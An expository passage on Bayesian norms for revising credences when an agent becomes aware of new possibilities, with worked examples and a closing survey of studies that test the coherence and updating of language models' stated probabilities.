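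Peter Brown's 1976 argument compares plans for changing credences by their expected value. Before rerunning the eleven checks, the diagnosing system could calculate this value for each plan, because every possibility on its list specified whether the checks would fail again. Each possibility therefore determined which credences the plan would prescribe, which fix the system would then choose, and how good the result would be. Brown proved that no plan has a higher expected value than conditionalizing. The system can't do this calculation for awareness growth. "The code is faulty" doesn't specify whether the system will later think of an expired certificate, and if it did, the system would already have thought of it. Plans for awareness growth therefore have no expected value, so the argument can't rank them, and the resulting norm is *Anything Goes*. An accuracy argument by Hilary Greaves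 and David Wallace fails in the same way.

One could fill the gap by judging the plans with a richer set of credences that agrees with the system's own wherever the two overlap. Leaving the old credences alone comes out best under every such set. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether we must judge the new credences by ones that agree with the old.

A second norm, which Pettigrew calls the *Weak Reflection Principle*, requires an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of the credences it might come to have. A descendant of David Lewis's Dutch book argument shows that an agent that violates the norm can be made to lose money. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that Jan is on the political left, and will end up with a credence of at least 0.6 however its awareness grows. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from the agent now for $50 that pays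 $100 if Jan is on the left, then sell it back later for at least $60. The agent loses at least $10 whatever Jan's politics are. An argument Pettigrew developed with R. A. Briggs also supports the principle on grounds of accuracy.

The principle allows some very strange plans. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in left and 1/2 in right. It plans to lower its credence in left to 5/12 if it learns to distinguish socialists from communists, and to lower its credence in right to 5/12 if it learns to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. Neither change has an apparent reason, but the principle permits both because they average out to 1/2. For nearly any change an agent has already made, we can imagine a second response that would have balanced it, so the principle rules out almost no such changes.

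The third norm comes from an argument by Dmitri Gallow in which the agent uses its old credences to choose its new ones. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent stops caring how accurate its credences would be in those cases. Its old credences then recommend conditionalizing. A refinement rules nothing out, so the old credences recommend themselves. Take the woman with credence 1/3 that Jan is a liberal, and score accuracy by the squared distance from the truth, where lower is better. By her old credences, the expected score of keeping 1/3 is

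1/3 × (2/3)² + 2/3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.22,

and the expected score of moving to 1/2 is 0.25. She should therefore keep her old credence, and her two kinds of liberal must share the third. Pettigrew calls this norm *Conservatism*. A parallel argument about practical decisions leads to the same result. After an expansion, both arguments fall silent, because the old credences cover only some of the possibilities and cannot be used to calculate an expected score over all of them.

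### When old credences lose their authority

Conservatism forbids the move to credences of one quarter that Pettigrew finds reasonable. He resolves the conflict by pointing out that Gallow's argument assumes the agent should still judge its new credences by its old ones. Pettigrew assumes that several sets of credences can be rational on the same evidence. (If only one set were ever rational, an agent could work out its credences afresh after each discovery and would need no rule linking new to old.) An agent's own set then has no advantage over the other rational ones except that it is the agent's current view of the world, and events can cause the agent to abandon that view.

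Awareness growth makes people reconsider their existing credences more often than evidence does, because they have usually considered that they might receive a given piece of evidence, whereas nobody can consider a specific new idea before having it. The effect is usually local. Someone who first hears of leftists may reconsider her credences about Jan's politics but not those about her breakfast or the number of white rhinos left in the wild. But a sceptical hypothesis, such as that the world began five minutes ago complete with false memories, might make her reconsider nearly all her credences. Schipper likewise says his model, in which a new idea can make an agent switch to a different set of credences, suits ideas that transform a person's outlook.

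An obvious worry is that agents could change their minds whenever they liked. Suppose someone has credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow and later switches to 0.7 without learning anything. Her two squared errors add up to 0.58 whether or not it rains. Holding 0.5 both times would have given 0.50, so she was certain to do worse than she could have. Pettigrew replies that by the time she switches, she can no longer choose 0.5 both times. Staying at 0.3 would give 0.98 if it rains and 0.18 if it doesn't, so staying isn't guaranteed to beat switching.

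The reply is correct about the choice she faces, but it leaves agents with a lot of freedom. Pettigrew holds that no norm governs when old credences should lose their authority. He only describes when they tend to lose it, which is when the agent realizes it would have started with different credences had it known of the new possibility. This fits the flat and Jan's politics. But someone who wants to stop believing an unwelcome conclusion could always find a new distinction and say it had shaken her confidence, without violating any rule on Pettigrew's account.

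### Expecting to think of something new

People often know that their awareness is likely to grow, even though they can't plan for a specific new idea. Someone going to an arts festival, for example, may expect to discover genres she has never heard of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson propose a norm for such people, *Awareness Reflection*. Under this norm, if you expect nothing to change before some later time except that you become more aware, your credence in any statement now should equal the credence you expect, on average, to have in it then.

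One argument for deferring to your later self's credences is that your later self will be just like you except more aware, so you have no reason not to defer. This norm does not apply if you expect drugs or a life-changing experience to alter how you think. It also requires you to have credences about your own future credences, which people often lack.

They support the norm with a Dutch book. Suppose a woman planning a trip to the beach has credence 0.4 in sun. She suspects that she has overlooked some kind of weather, and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that identifying it will lower her credence in sun to 0.2. Otherwise she expects it to stay at 0.4. Her expected future credence is 0.3, so she violates the norm. Suppose also that she treats the drop as irrelevant to whether the sun will shine, so her present credence in sun, conditional on the drop, is still 0.4. A bookmaker sells her three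 bets today, each at a price she considers fair. If her credence drops, he buys a bet on sun from her at her new price.

| Bet | Price | If her credence drops | If it stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wins $100 if her credence drops and it is sunny | She pays $20 | She wins $100 if it is sunny | She wins nothing |
| She wins $40 if her credence does not drop | She pays $20 | She wins nothing | She wins $40 |
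| She wins $20 if her credence drops | She pays $10 | She wins $20 | She wins nothing |
| Later, she sells a $100 ticket on sun | She receives $20 | She owes $100 if it is sunny | No sale |
| Overall result | | She loses $10 | She loses $10 |

If her credence drops, the first and last bets cancel out whatever the weather, and she has paid $50 and received $40. If it doesn't drop, she has still paid $50 and received $40.

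Awareness Reflection constrains your expected credences but allows the odds to change. In Steele and Stefánsson's own version of the example, you have credence 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some other weather. Once you identify the other weather, you expect to have credence 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud, or the reverse, and you consider these two outcomes equally likely. Your expected credence in each is 0.4, as the norm requires. But you are certain that the odds between sun and cloud, which are now even, will become 3 to 1 in favor of one or the other. You therefore expect to break the ratio rule, and this Dutch book cannot be used against you.

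Steele and Stefánsson apply the same idea to preferences. Suppose you would rather go to the beach than stay home, but predict that you will prefer staying home once you have identified the other weather. You should then be willing to pay now to commit yourself to the beach, and so to act on less awareness instead of more. They consider this irrational, but not the decision of a tired father of toddlers to have a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard the sleepless nights were.

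Suppose the diagnosing system finds from its records that its credence in the leading suspect usually falls when it thinks of further hypotheses. If it has no reason to expect equally large rises in other cases, Awareness Reflection implies that its present credence in faulty code is too high, and that it should lower that credence before it thinks of anything new. But its credences in faulty code and a faulty machine sum to 1, so it can lower the first without raising the second only if it gives some credence to an explanation it cannot yet describe.

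## How much probability a new hypothesis should get

Under reverse Bayesianism, an agent keeps the odds between its old hypotheses but can give a new one any share of its credence. In a simpler version of the failed-tests example, the diagnosing system starts with credence 0.5 in faulty code and 0.5 in a faulty machine, and then notices that every failed check contacts an outside server. It gives this observation probability 0.2 if the code is faulty and 0.1 if the machine is, so conditionalizing brings its credences to 2/3 and 1/3. It then thinks of the expired certificate, which would give the observation probability 0.9. The system can keep the old odds at 2 to 1, but it still has to decide how much credence to move from the old hypotheses to the new one.

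### Carving hypotheses out of a catch-all

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists could keep an open mind by including a catch-all among their hypotheses. In John Earman's later description, whenever someone proposes a new theory, scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability for it and leave their credences in the other theories alone. If the system begins with 0.45 in faulty code, 0.45 in a faulty machine and 0.10 in the catch-all, it can give 0.06 to the certificate and keep 0.04 for whatever else it has missed.

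Shaving off preserves the old odds, as the ratio rule does, but it also caps the new hypothesis's probability at what the agent had already set aside for the catch-all. Earman objected that each new hypothesis draws on what the previous ones left, so later hypotheses start with less and less. If every new hypothesis takes half of a catch-all that began at 0.10, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth about 0.0001. Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, which introduce radically new theories.

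Shimony did not want to assign the catch-all a probability. Richard Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose one, since we know nothing about the possibilities we are unaware of. Wesley Salmon noted in 1990 that, to conditionalize, an agent also needs the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, including the catch-all. But the catch-all covers every theory nobody has thought of yet, and some of these would make the evidence certain while others would make it very unlikely. Salmon thought that estimating an overall probability for the evidence under the catch-all would mean guessing the future history of science.

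Suppose the system had started with a credence of 0.4 in each of its two hypotheses and 0.2 in a catch-all. If its observation was impossible under the catch-all, its credence in faulty code should now be 0.67. If the observation was certain under the catch-all, its credence should be 0.25 in faulty code and 0.625 in the catch-all. The system cannot determine where between these extremes its credences should be, only that faulty code is still twice as likely as a faulty machine.

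This is less of a problem when the catch-all has a low probability. One speaker in the discussion reproduced in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*, considers a "something else" hypothesis quite workable, as long as one can in good faith think it rather improbable. If the catch-all had a probability of only 0.01, the system's credence in faulty code would end up between 0.62 and 0.67, however the catch-all relates to the evidence.

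This defence fails in the food inspector's case. Her five positive tests had a probability of about one in six thousand, averaged over her two hypotheses about the kitchen. If she had started with 0.01 in a catch-all, her credence in it afterwards could have been anything from 0 to 0.98. A small reserve stops being negligible when the evidence fits all the listed hypotheses badly, which is when an agent most needs to know whether it has missed something.

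### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn agree that nobody can give the catch-all a definite credence, and their theory doesn't require one. It has two versions, *vocal* and *silent*.

In the vocal version, the agent writes a symbol where a number should be. Let τ be its credence in the catch-all before the evidence, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let x be the probability of the evidence under the catch-all. The system's starting credence in each of its two hypotheses is then 0.5 × (1 − τ). After the observation, its credence in faulty code is

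0.1 × (1 − τ) / [0.15 × (1 − τ) + τx].

The system cannot calculate this. But its credence in a faulty machine has the same unknown denominator, with a numerator of 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the denominator cancels when it compares the two credences, leaving odds of 2 to 1. When it thinks of the certificate, it splits τ into a part for the new hypothesis and a smaller unknown remainder. It does this *retroactively*, by deciding what share the certificate should have had among the listed hypotheses before the evidence came in. It then scores all three hypotheses against that evidence.

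In the silent version, the agent doesn't mention the catch-all. All its credences are conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. When it thinks of another hypothesis, it adds that hypothesis to the list. It may then assign the new hypothesis a posterior probability directly and scale down the probabilities of the others. The table compares these two uses of the number 0.2.

| | Faulty code | Faulty machine | Expired certificate |
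|---|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.50 | 0.50 | not considered |
| After the observation | 0.67 | 0.33 | not considered |
| Share of 0.2 assigned after the evidence | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Prior of 0.2 applied retroactively | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

In the third row, the system multiplies 2/3 and 1/3 by 0.8. In the last row, it starts over with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It multiplies each by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, which gives 0.08, 0.04 and 0.18, then divides by their total of 0.30 to get the new credences. The odds of faulty code to a faulty machine are 2 to 1 in both rows, so the ratio rule doesn't determine which method is right. The choice matters in practice because only the last row makes the certificate the first thing to check.

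The system can also work backwards from a share to the prior it implies. The observation has probability 0.9 if the certificate has expired and an average probability of 0.15 under the two old hypotheses, so it multiplies the odds that the certificate has expired by 6. A share of 0.2 after the evidence therefore implies a prior of 0.04.

Wenmackers and Romeijn think the silent version allows too much freedom, because an agent can set a new hypothesis's probability without considering how well it fits the old evidence. The vocal version puts unknown terms in every calculation. They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when a new hypothesis appears. If the food inspector does this and gives her three hypotheses equal priors, contaminated test strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if her prior for contaminated strips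 were a thousand times smaller than her prior for a careless kitchen, contaminated strips would still end up about three times as probable.

This approach answers Earman's complaint about shrinking shares, because a catch-all without a fixed probability cannot be depleted. Wenmackers and Romeijn grant that the complaint applies again as soon as someone gives τ a value. They also accept that their agent can state its confidence in a hypothesis only on the assumption that the truth is on its list. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has to act. To decide whether repairing the machine is worth an hour's work, the system needs to know how likely the repair is to succeed, and it cannot work that out just from knowing that a faulty machine is half as likely as faulty code.

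Romanovskiy considers this theory the best way to include a catch-all, but argues that no general requirement to include one exists.

### Does every agent have a catch-all?

de Canson argues that the case against definite credences in a catch-all fails. Critics infer from the fact that we cannot spell out what a catch-all says that we cannot judge how it relates to our evidence. But suppose the person with the wrapped book knows that the giver loves experimental literature. She may reasonably think it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems, without having any other genre in mind. A physicist who knows how many successful theories scientists have abandoned may likewise be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true one.

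Listed hypotheses can also be as obscure as a catch-all. If a physicist tells a layperson that the two candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, the layperson understands neither of them any better than "something else". De Canson adds that nothing in standard Bayesian theory distinguishes catch-alls from other statements. Anyone with a credence in rain also has one in "no rain", which covers everything else the weather might do. We could equally start from "dry" and treat rain as the remainder. On this view, even an agent that never expects a discovery has a credence in what its list leaves out, and awareness growth means getting better at telling possibilities apart.

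These examples show that an agent can sometimes have good grounds for a credence in the catch-all, but they help less with Salmon's difficulty. If the person with the book now weighs the parcel, she needs the probability that it would weigh that much if it held a kind of book she has never imagined, and she can infer little about that from her friend's taste in literature.

Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that a model in which every discovery refines an old possibility would be more elegant than their own. They also grant, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, that wise people often reason about very abstract possibilities. But they object that a true catch-all stands for *all* the other ways the world might be. An agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to understand what remains, and the idea of such a set may not be coherent.

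Their other reason is that some people do not suspect they are missing anything. A modeller could give these people a catch-all with credence 0, but that would describe their situation from a wiser person's point of view, and Steele and Stefánsson want to know how people should reason from their own. They allow a *subjective catch-all* for people who suspect a gap, which covers only the possibilities the person thinks she may have left out.

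They apply this to solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead given any outcome she can list, yet refuse because of outcomes she cannot describe. Suppose she gives the listed outcomes a total credence of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the unlisted ones, and on average values the listed outcomes at 10 more than doing nothing. If she still refuses, her decision shows that she expects the unlisted outcomes to be worse than doing nothing by more than 90 on average, since 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90.

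The two sides disagree less about the diagnosing system than about people in general, because their dispute is about agents that have never suspected they left a possibility out. If the system's records show that it has overlooked causes before, it may have a credence in "a cause I have not listed" on either view.

### Agents that expect surprises

In Karni and Vierø's original model, agents always believe that their list of consequences is complete, however often they have been wrong. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, drop this assumption by adding a consequence called "none of the above". If the diagnosing system has two possible fixes, each can now lead to passing checks, failing checks or something else, so there are nine states. The system can fully describe only the four in which both fixes lead to passing or failing checks.

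When the system discovers that the checks can hang, its nine states become sixteen, nine of which it can fully describe. One ratio rule preserves the odds among the four original states it could already fully describe. Another preserves the odds among the other five original states, each of which is now a group of finer states. But the odds between the four and the five may change.

Discoveries can therefore make an agent expect either fewer surprises or more. Suppose the system initially gave a total probability of 0.10 to the five states that included an unlisted result. After thinking of hanging checks, it may give only 0.04 to results it still cannot name. Karni and Vierø compare this to exploration of the Earth, where each region that explorers found left fewer to find. But the discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA opened up new questions, and after a discovery of that kind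 the system might raise its probability for unlisted results from 0.10 to 0.15.

Their model shows how to infer an agent's credence from its choices, but it does not determine which response is right. For example, if the system values a ticket that pays $100 when a fix has an unlisted result as much as a 10% chance of winning $100 in a fair lottery, its credence in such a result is 0.10.

The model also includes how much an agent fears or welcomes the unknown. Karni and Vierø's example is a voyage from Spain to India, either by the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope or by sailing west, which nobody has tried. Let a safe arrival be worth 1 and a shipwreck 0. Suppose the familiar route has a 0.8 chance of a safe arrival and a 0.2 chance of shipwreck. The western route has a 0.7 chance of a safe arrival, a 0.1 chance of shipwreck and a 0.2 chance of something unimagined. Sailing west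 is then better only if the captain values the unimagined result at more than 0.5. Two captains with the same credences could choose differently because one is more optimistic about the unknown.

### Estimating the chance of something new

An agent can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise from past cases. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose the diagnosing system has a log of 100 past failures and the cause engineers found for each. Five causes appear exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure has a cause missing from the log is 5/100, or 0.05.

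This is because exactly five of the 100 entries in the log have a cause that appears in none of the other 99. If the next failure is like a randomly chosen entry, it should have about a 5% chance of having a new cause.

The estimate is 0 if every cause appears at least twice, which is too confident. The *Dirichlet process*, a Bayesian model that allows for unlimited types, avoids this. After n observations, the next one is of a new type with probability

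α/(n + α),

and of a type already seen k times with probability k/(n + α). The number α is positive, and a higher value means that the agent expects more variety. With α = 5 and n = 100, the chance of a new type is 5/105, or about 0.048. For a fixed α, this figure stays the same whether all 100 failures had one cause or each had a different one. Good–Turing would give 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Statisticians can reduce the difference by estimating α from the data, but then α no longer represents only what the agent expected in advance.

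In 1992 the mathematician Sandy Zabell, drawing on work by John Kingman, found a justification for a rule like this for predicting new species, which Augustus De Morgan had proposed in 1838 without defending it. A naturalist who has not yet seen any animals in a new place may have no credences about particular species, because she does not know what they are. But she can have credences about patterns, such as the first two animals being of the same species and the third being different. Zabell's central assumption was that a pattern's probability depends only on how many animals fall into each group, not on the order in which they appear. With α = 1, for example, the rule gives a probability of 1/6 to each of the three patterns in which exactly two of the first three animals match.

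All these estimates assume that the observations come from one stable source, that their order carries no information, and that observers can tell afterwards which type each one was. A log of software failures may roughly satisfy these assumptions until the company changes its equipment or suppliers.

Scientific theories rarely satisfy these conditions. Scientists look for new theories when the old ones run into trouble, and they build each theory on earlier ones, so the order in which theories appear matters a great deal. Thinking of a theory also doesn't show that it is true, whereas seeing an animal shows that its species exists. There is also no agreed way to count theories. Two versions of general relativity could count as one type or two, and the choice affects how many types have appeared only once.

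Even a good estimate of the total probability of unseen causes does not show how to divide it among particular new hypotheses. If the system uses the log to estimate a probability of 0.05 for all causes not recorded there, it still has to judge how much of that belongs to expired certificates. If it assigns them four fifths, their prior is 0.04. Retroactively updating that prior on the observation about outside servers then gives the certificate hypothesis a credence of about 0.20 among the three listed hypotheses.

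### When the evidence suggested the hypothesis

The system must not use today's failures to set the 0.04. Agents often think of a hypothesis because of the evidence, and so risk counting that evidence twice. Suppose the system notices that every failed check contacts an outside server, thinks of the certificate, and gives it a credence of 0.20. That figure already reflects the observation. If the system then treats 0.20 as a prior and updates on the same observation, its credence rises to 0.60. Repeating the mistake would raise it to 0.90 without any new evidence.

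Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates or other objective information to set the retroactive prior. The system could look up how often certificates caused failures at similar companies before today. Without such records, it has to imagine how plausible it would have found the certificate explanation before seeing the evidence, which raises the difficulties with counterfactual credences again.

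An agent can also invent hypotheses that fit past evidence too well, like Howson's example of the hypothesis that a coin was bound to land exactly as it did. If, after every morning's failures, the system proposed a hidden fault that was bound to cause exactly those failures, each new hypothesis might become more probable than any other on its list.

If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, its predictions are guaranteed to merge with those of the true hypothesis in the long run. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and De Heide, 2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism does not preserve this guarantee, because an endless stream of false, overfitted hypotheses can keep the agent from settling on the truth. The paper proposes a *forward-looking* version that keeps a form of the guarantee. In this version, the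 agent limits the priors of new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had assigned the past evidence the same probability that the agent assigned at the time.

The diagnosing system had given its observation a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. If it also uses 0.15, instead of 0.9, as the probability of the observation under the certificate hypothesis, that hypothesis keeps its prior of 0.2. The three credences are then 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, the same as if the system had assigned the new hypothesis its share after the evidence. The certificate hypothesis can then gain credence only from new evidence, such as the certificate's expiry date.

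This protects the agent from hypotheses it invents itself, but it also stops old evidence from supporting a good new one. The food inspector could no longer count her five positive results as evidence that the strips are contaminated, though she could easily test that hypothesis by dipping a fresh strip in clean water. A physicist who first heard of general relativity in 1915 would have had to set Mercury's orbit aside and wait for the eclipse observations of 1919. The forward-looking rule therefore best suits an agent that generates many hypotheses and can test them easily. If new tests are hard to run and the agent has a well-founded prior, it does better to score the new hypothesis on the old evidence, counting that evidence only once.

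## How language models revise stated probabilities

The rules described so far take an agent's credences as given. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It has no list of credences to look up, so researchers must first choose how to measure them.

### Reading a credence from a model

The simplest way is to ask for a number. Researchers can also read *token probabilities*, which the model computes for every possible next token before choosing one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this for the digit that follows "0." when a model states its confidence, counting each digit as the midpoint of its range. If the model gives probability 0.2 to the digit 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the reading is

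0.2 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.76.

A third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.

These readings can differ even when the model is working well. A model that puts the chance of rain at 0.7 may answer "yes" every time it has to guess, so repeated sampling gives 1.0. Token probabilities depend on wording, because "faulty code" and "a bug in the code" split the probability of one hypothesis. Stated numbers reflect habits of speech. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

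*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods of measuring a model's confidence across 30 combinations of conditions. It found repeated sampling the most informative, though it took about ten times as much computation as a single answer. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated numbers rank above or below token probabilities can depend on how researchers compare them. The choice of method also affects how well a model appears to revise its beliefs. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), belief changes read from a model's internal activity were much closer to Bayes's rule in early rounds than the changes the model stated.

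Most of the tests below use the probabilities that a model states. Measuring the same model's credences another way might give a different result.

### Pricing an inconsistency

Checking a forecast against the outcome can take years, but researchers can check immediately whether several forecasts are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini followed ten logical rules. They asked each model related questions separately and treated its answers as market prices. A trader who moves a price from q to p gains ln(p/q) dollars if the statement is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it is false, where a negative gain is a loss.

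Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "the candidate will win" and 0.60 to "the candidate will not win". A trader can move the two prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which sum to 1. The total gain is then

ln(0.4495/0.50) + ln(0.4495/0.40) ≈ 0.01 if the candidate wins, and

ln(0.5505/0.50) + ln(0.5505/0.60) ≈ 0.01 if the candidate loses.

The guaranteed profit of about one cent is the *arbitrage*, and it measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.10 away from summing to 1, but the trader makes nearly six cents from them because this market penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

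Paleka and colleagues counted a model as failing when someone could guarantee a profit of at least one cent by betting against its stated probabilities. With questions from two forecasting websites, o1-mini failed on 58% of pairs made up of a statement and its negation. It failed on 27% of pairs in which one statement entails the other, by giving the entailing statement a higher probability than the one it entails.

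Violations of some rules also predicted worse forecasts. Forecasters that more strongly violated the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B) were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o-mini's answers with the trader's corrected prices. It was more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster can easily satisfy a few rules without being consistent in general. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation test.

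Newer models still make such errors. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, using 100 combinations of stock and date. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events that cover one, two or three of those ranges. One model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to an adjacent range, and 0.8167 to the two together. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its event occurs, and the model's probabilities are the prices in dollars. Someone who buys a ticket on each range and sells one on the combination makes 3.3 cents whatever the return, or 1.1 cents per ticket.

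The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy. In further tests, the coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on the prompt. Adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made them significantly less coherent, and some irrelevant notes increased the profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. This sensitivity to the prompt resembles the fragmented state of mind that Elga and Rayo describe. Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions.

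Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder task, in which the model has to infer a hidden fact from records. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the records bear on whether one of these sources is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the source is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 if it is not. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

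0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate session and compared a model's direct answer with the probability its other answers implied. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. He also asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly averaged out across wordings. Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial lasting gaps. Models that reasoned longer were no more coherent.

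When a model's two answers differed widely, its direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed, so a large gap was a useful warning of error. The estimates of lasting inconsistency are rough because they rest on only 83 cases.

All these tests concern the credences a model holds at one time, which Hacking distinguished from how an agent changes them. A model could pass every test and still respond badly to new information.

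### Predictable changes of mind

A Bayesian can expect its credence to change, but its expected later credence must equal its present one. This is the *martingale property*. Before rerunning the checks, the diagnosing system had credence 0.60 in faulty code. It gave probability 0.58 to a second failure, which would raise that credence to 0.93, and 0.42 to a pass, which would lower it to 0.14. The average of these two later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.60. Awareness Reflection applies the same requirement to an agent that expects only to think of new possibilities.

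Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on data given in a prompt, such as a series of results from one source whose order carries no information. They found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. They concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, though the models they tested are now more than two years old.

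*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the martingale property to written reasoning, where a model receives no new data. A logically omniscient agent would not change its credences in this situation. An agent that learns by thinking, as Hacking allows, may change them, but the martingale property still applies if it revises by conditionalization.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from an internet forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each stage. The *Martingale Score* is the slope of the line that best predicts the change in belief from the earlier belief, and the ideal score is 0. With a score of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.8 tends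 to move 0.05 further upward than one that starts at 0.3.

When reasoning step by step, the models tended to become more confident of whatever they already leaned towards. The score for this tendency was positive in 51 of the 54 setups, and averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced the score. In forecasting, the models' predictions were less accurate in setups with larger scores.

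He and colleagues call this tendency *belief entrenchment*, but the score can be positive for other reasons. Reasoning often begins tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion, and a judge may mistake the change of tone for a change of belief. Human judges largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they could make the same mistake. A Bayesian also expects its changes in belief to average out, but they may not do so over real questions. If events that a cautious forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 happen 90% of the time, good reasoning will tend to raise those forecasts, and the score will be positive without any entrenchment. The score's link with inaccurate forecasts counts against this explanation, but doesn't rule it out for opinions on questions that have no agreed answer.

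*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that noisy readings of belief also bias the score, and it corrects for this in its own tests. If the errors at different stages are independent, the bias is downward, because a starting reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. Such errors would therefore hide entrenchment rather than falsely suggest it.

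### Adding an answer to the list

The closest available test of reverse Bayesianism is to add an answer option and see whether the odds between the old ones change. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%. In this example, removing an option that rarely received any probability changes the odds from 12:1 to 5:1.

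In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether the odds between two options stay the same when the other options change. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it receives. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then made 299,463 calls asking Jev to classify customer requests and news stories. They measured the odds between the right answer and the most probable wrong one on 647 items where both had non-negligible probability.

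Every kind of added option changed these odds. In the two main sets of requests, the typical change was a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for variation between identical calls. The odds changed even when the new option was an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. With 255 options, the typical change was a factor of about 2.8. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open model and also found that the odds kept shifting as the list grew.

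The most revealing test used a paraphrase of the wrong answer as the new option, which is a reason not to conclude that Jev violates the ratio rule.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.66 | 0.34 | not listed |
| Prediction if the odds between listed options stay fixed | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Prediction if both wordings share one possibility | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
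| Measured | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A paraphrase of the wrong answer adds a label but no new possibility. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the odds between states fixed, so the right answer should stay at 0.66, just as the second design on the coin should not make tails more likely. Jev came close to this, although it divided the wrong answer's share unevenly between the two wordings. Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately, kept the odds between the original options almost unchanged, so adding the paraphrase lowered the right answer's probability. Fixed odds between labels can therefore be a sign of worse judgement.

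The changes caused by unrelated options cannot be justified in this way. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option eliminated these changes, but choosing the option with the highest resulting probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

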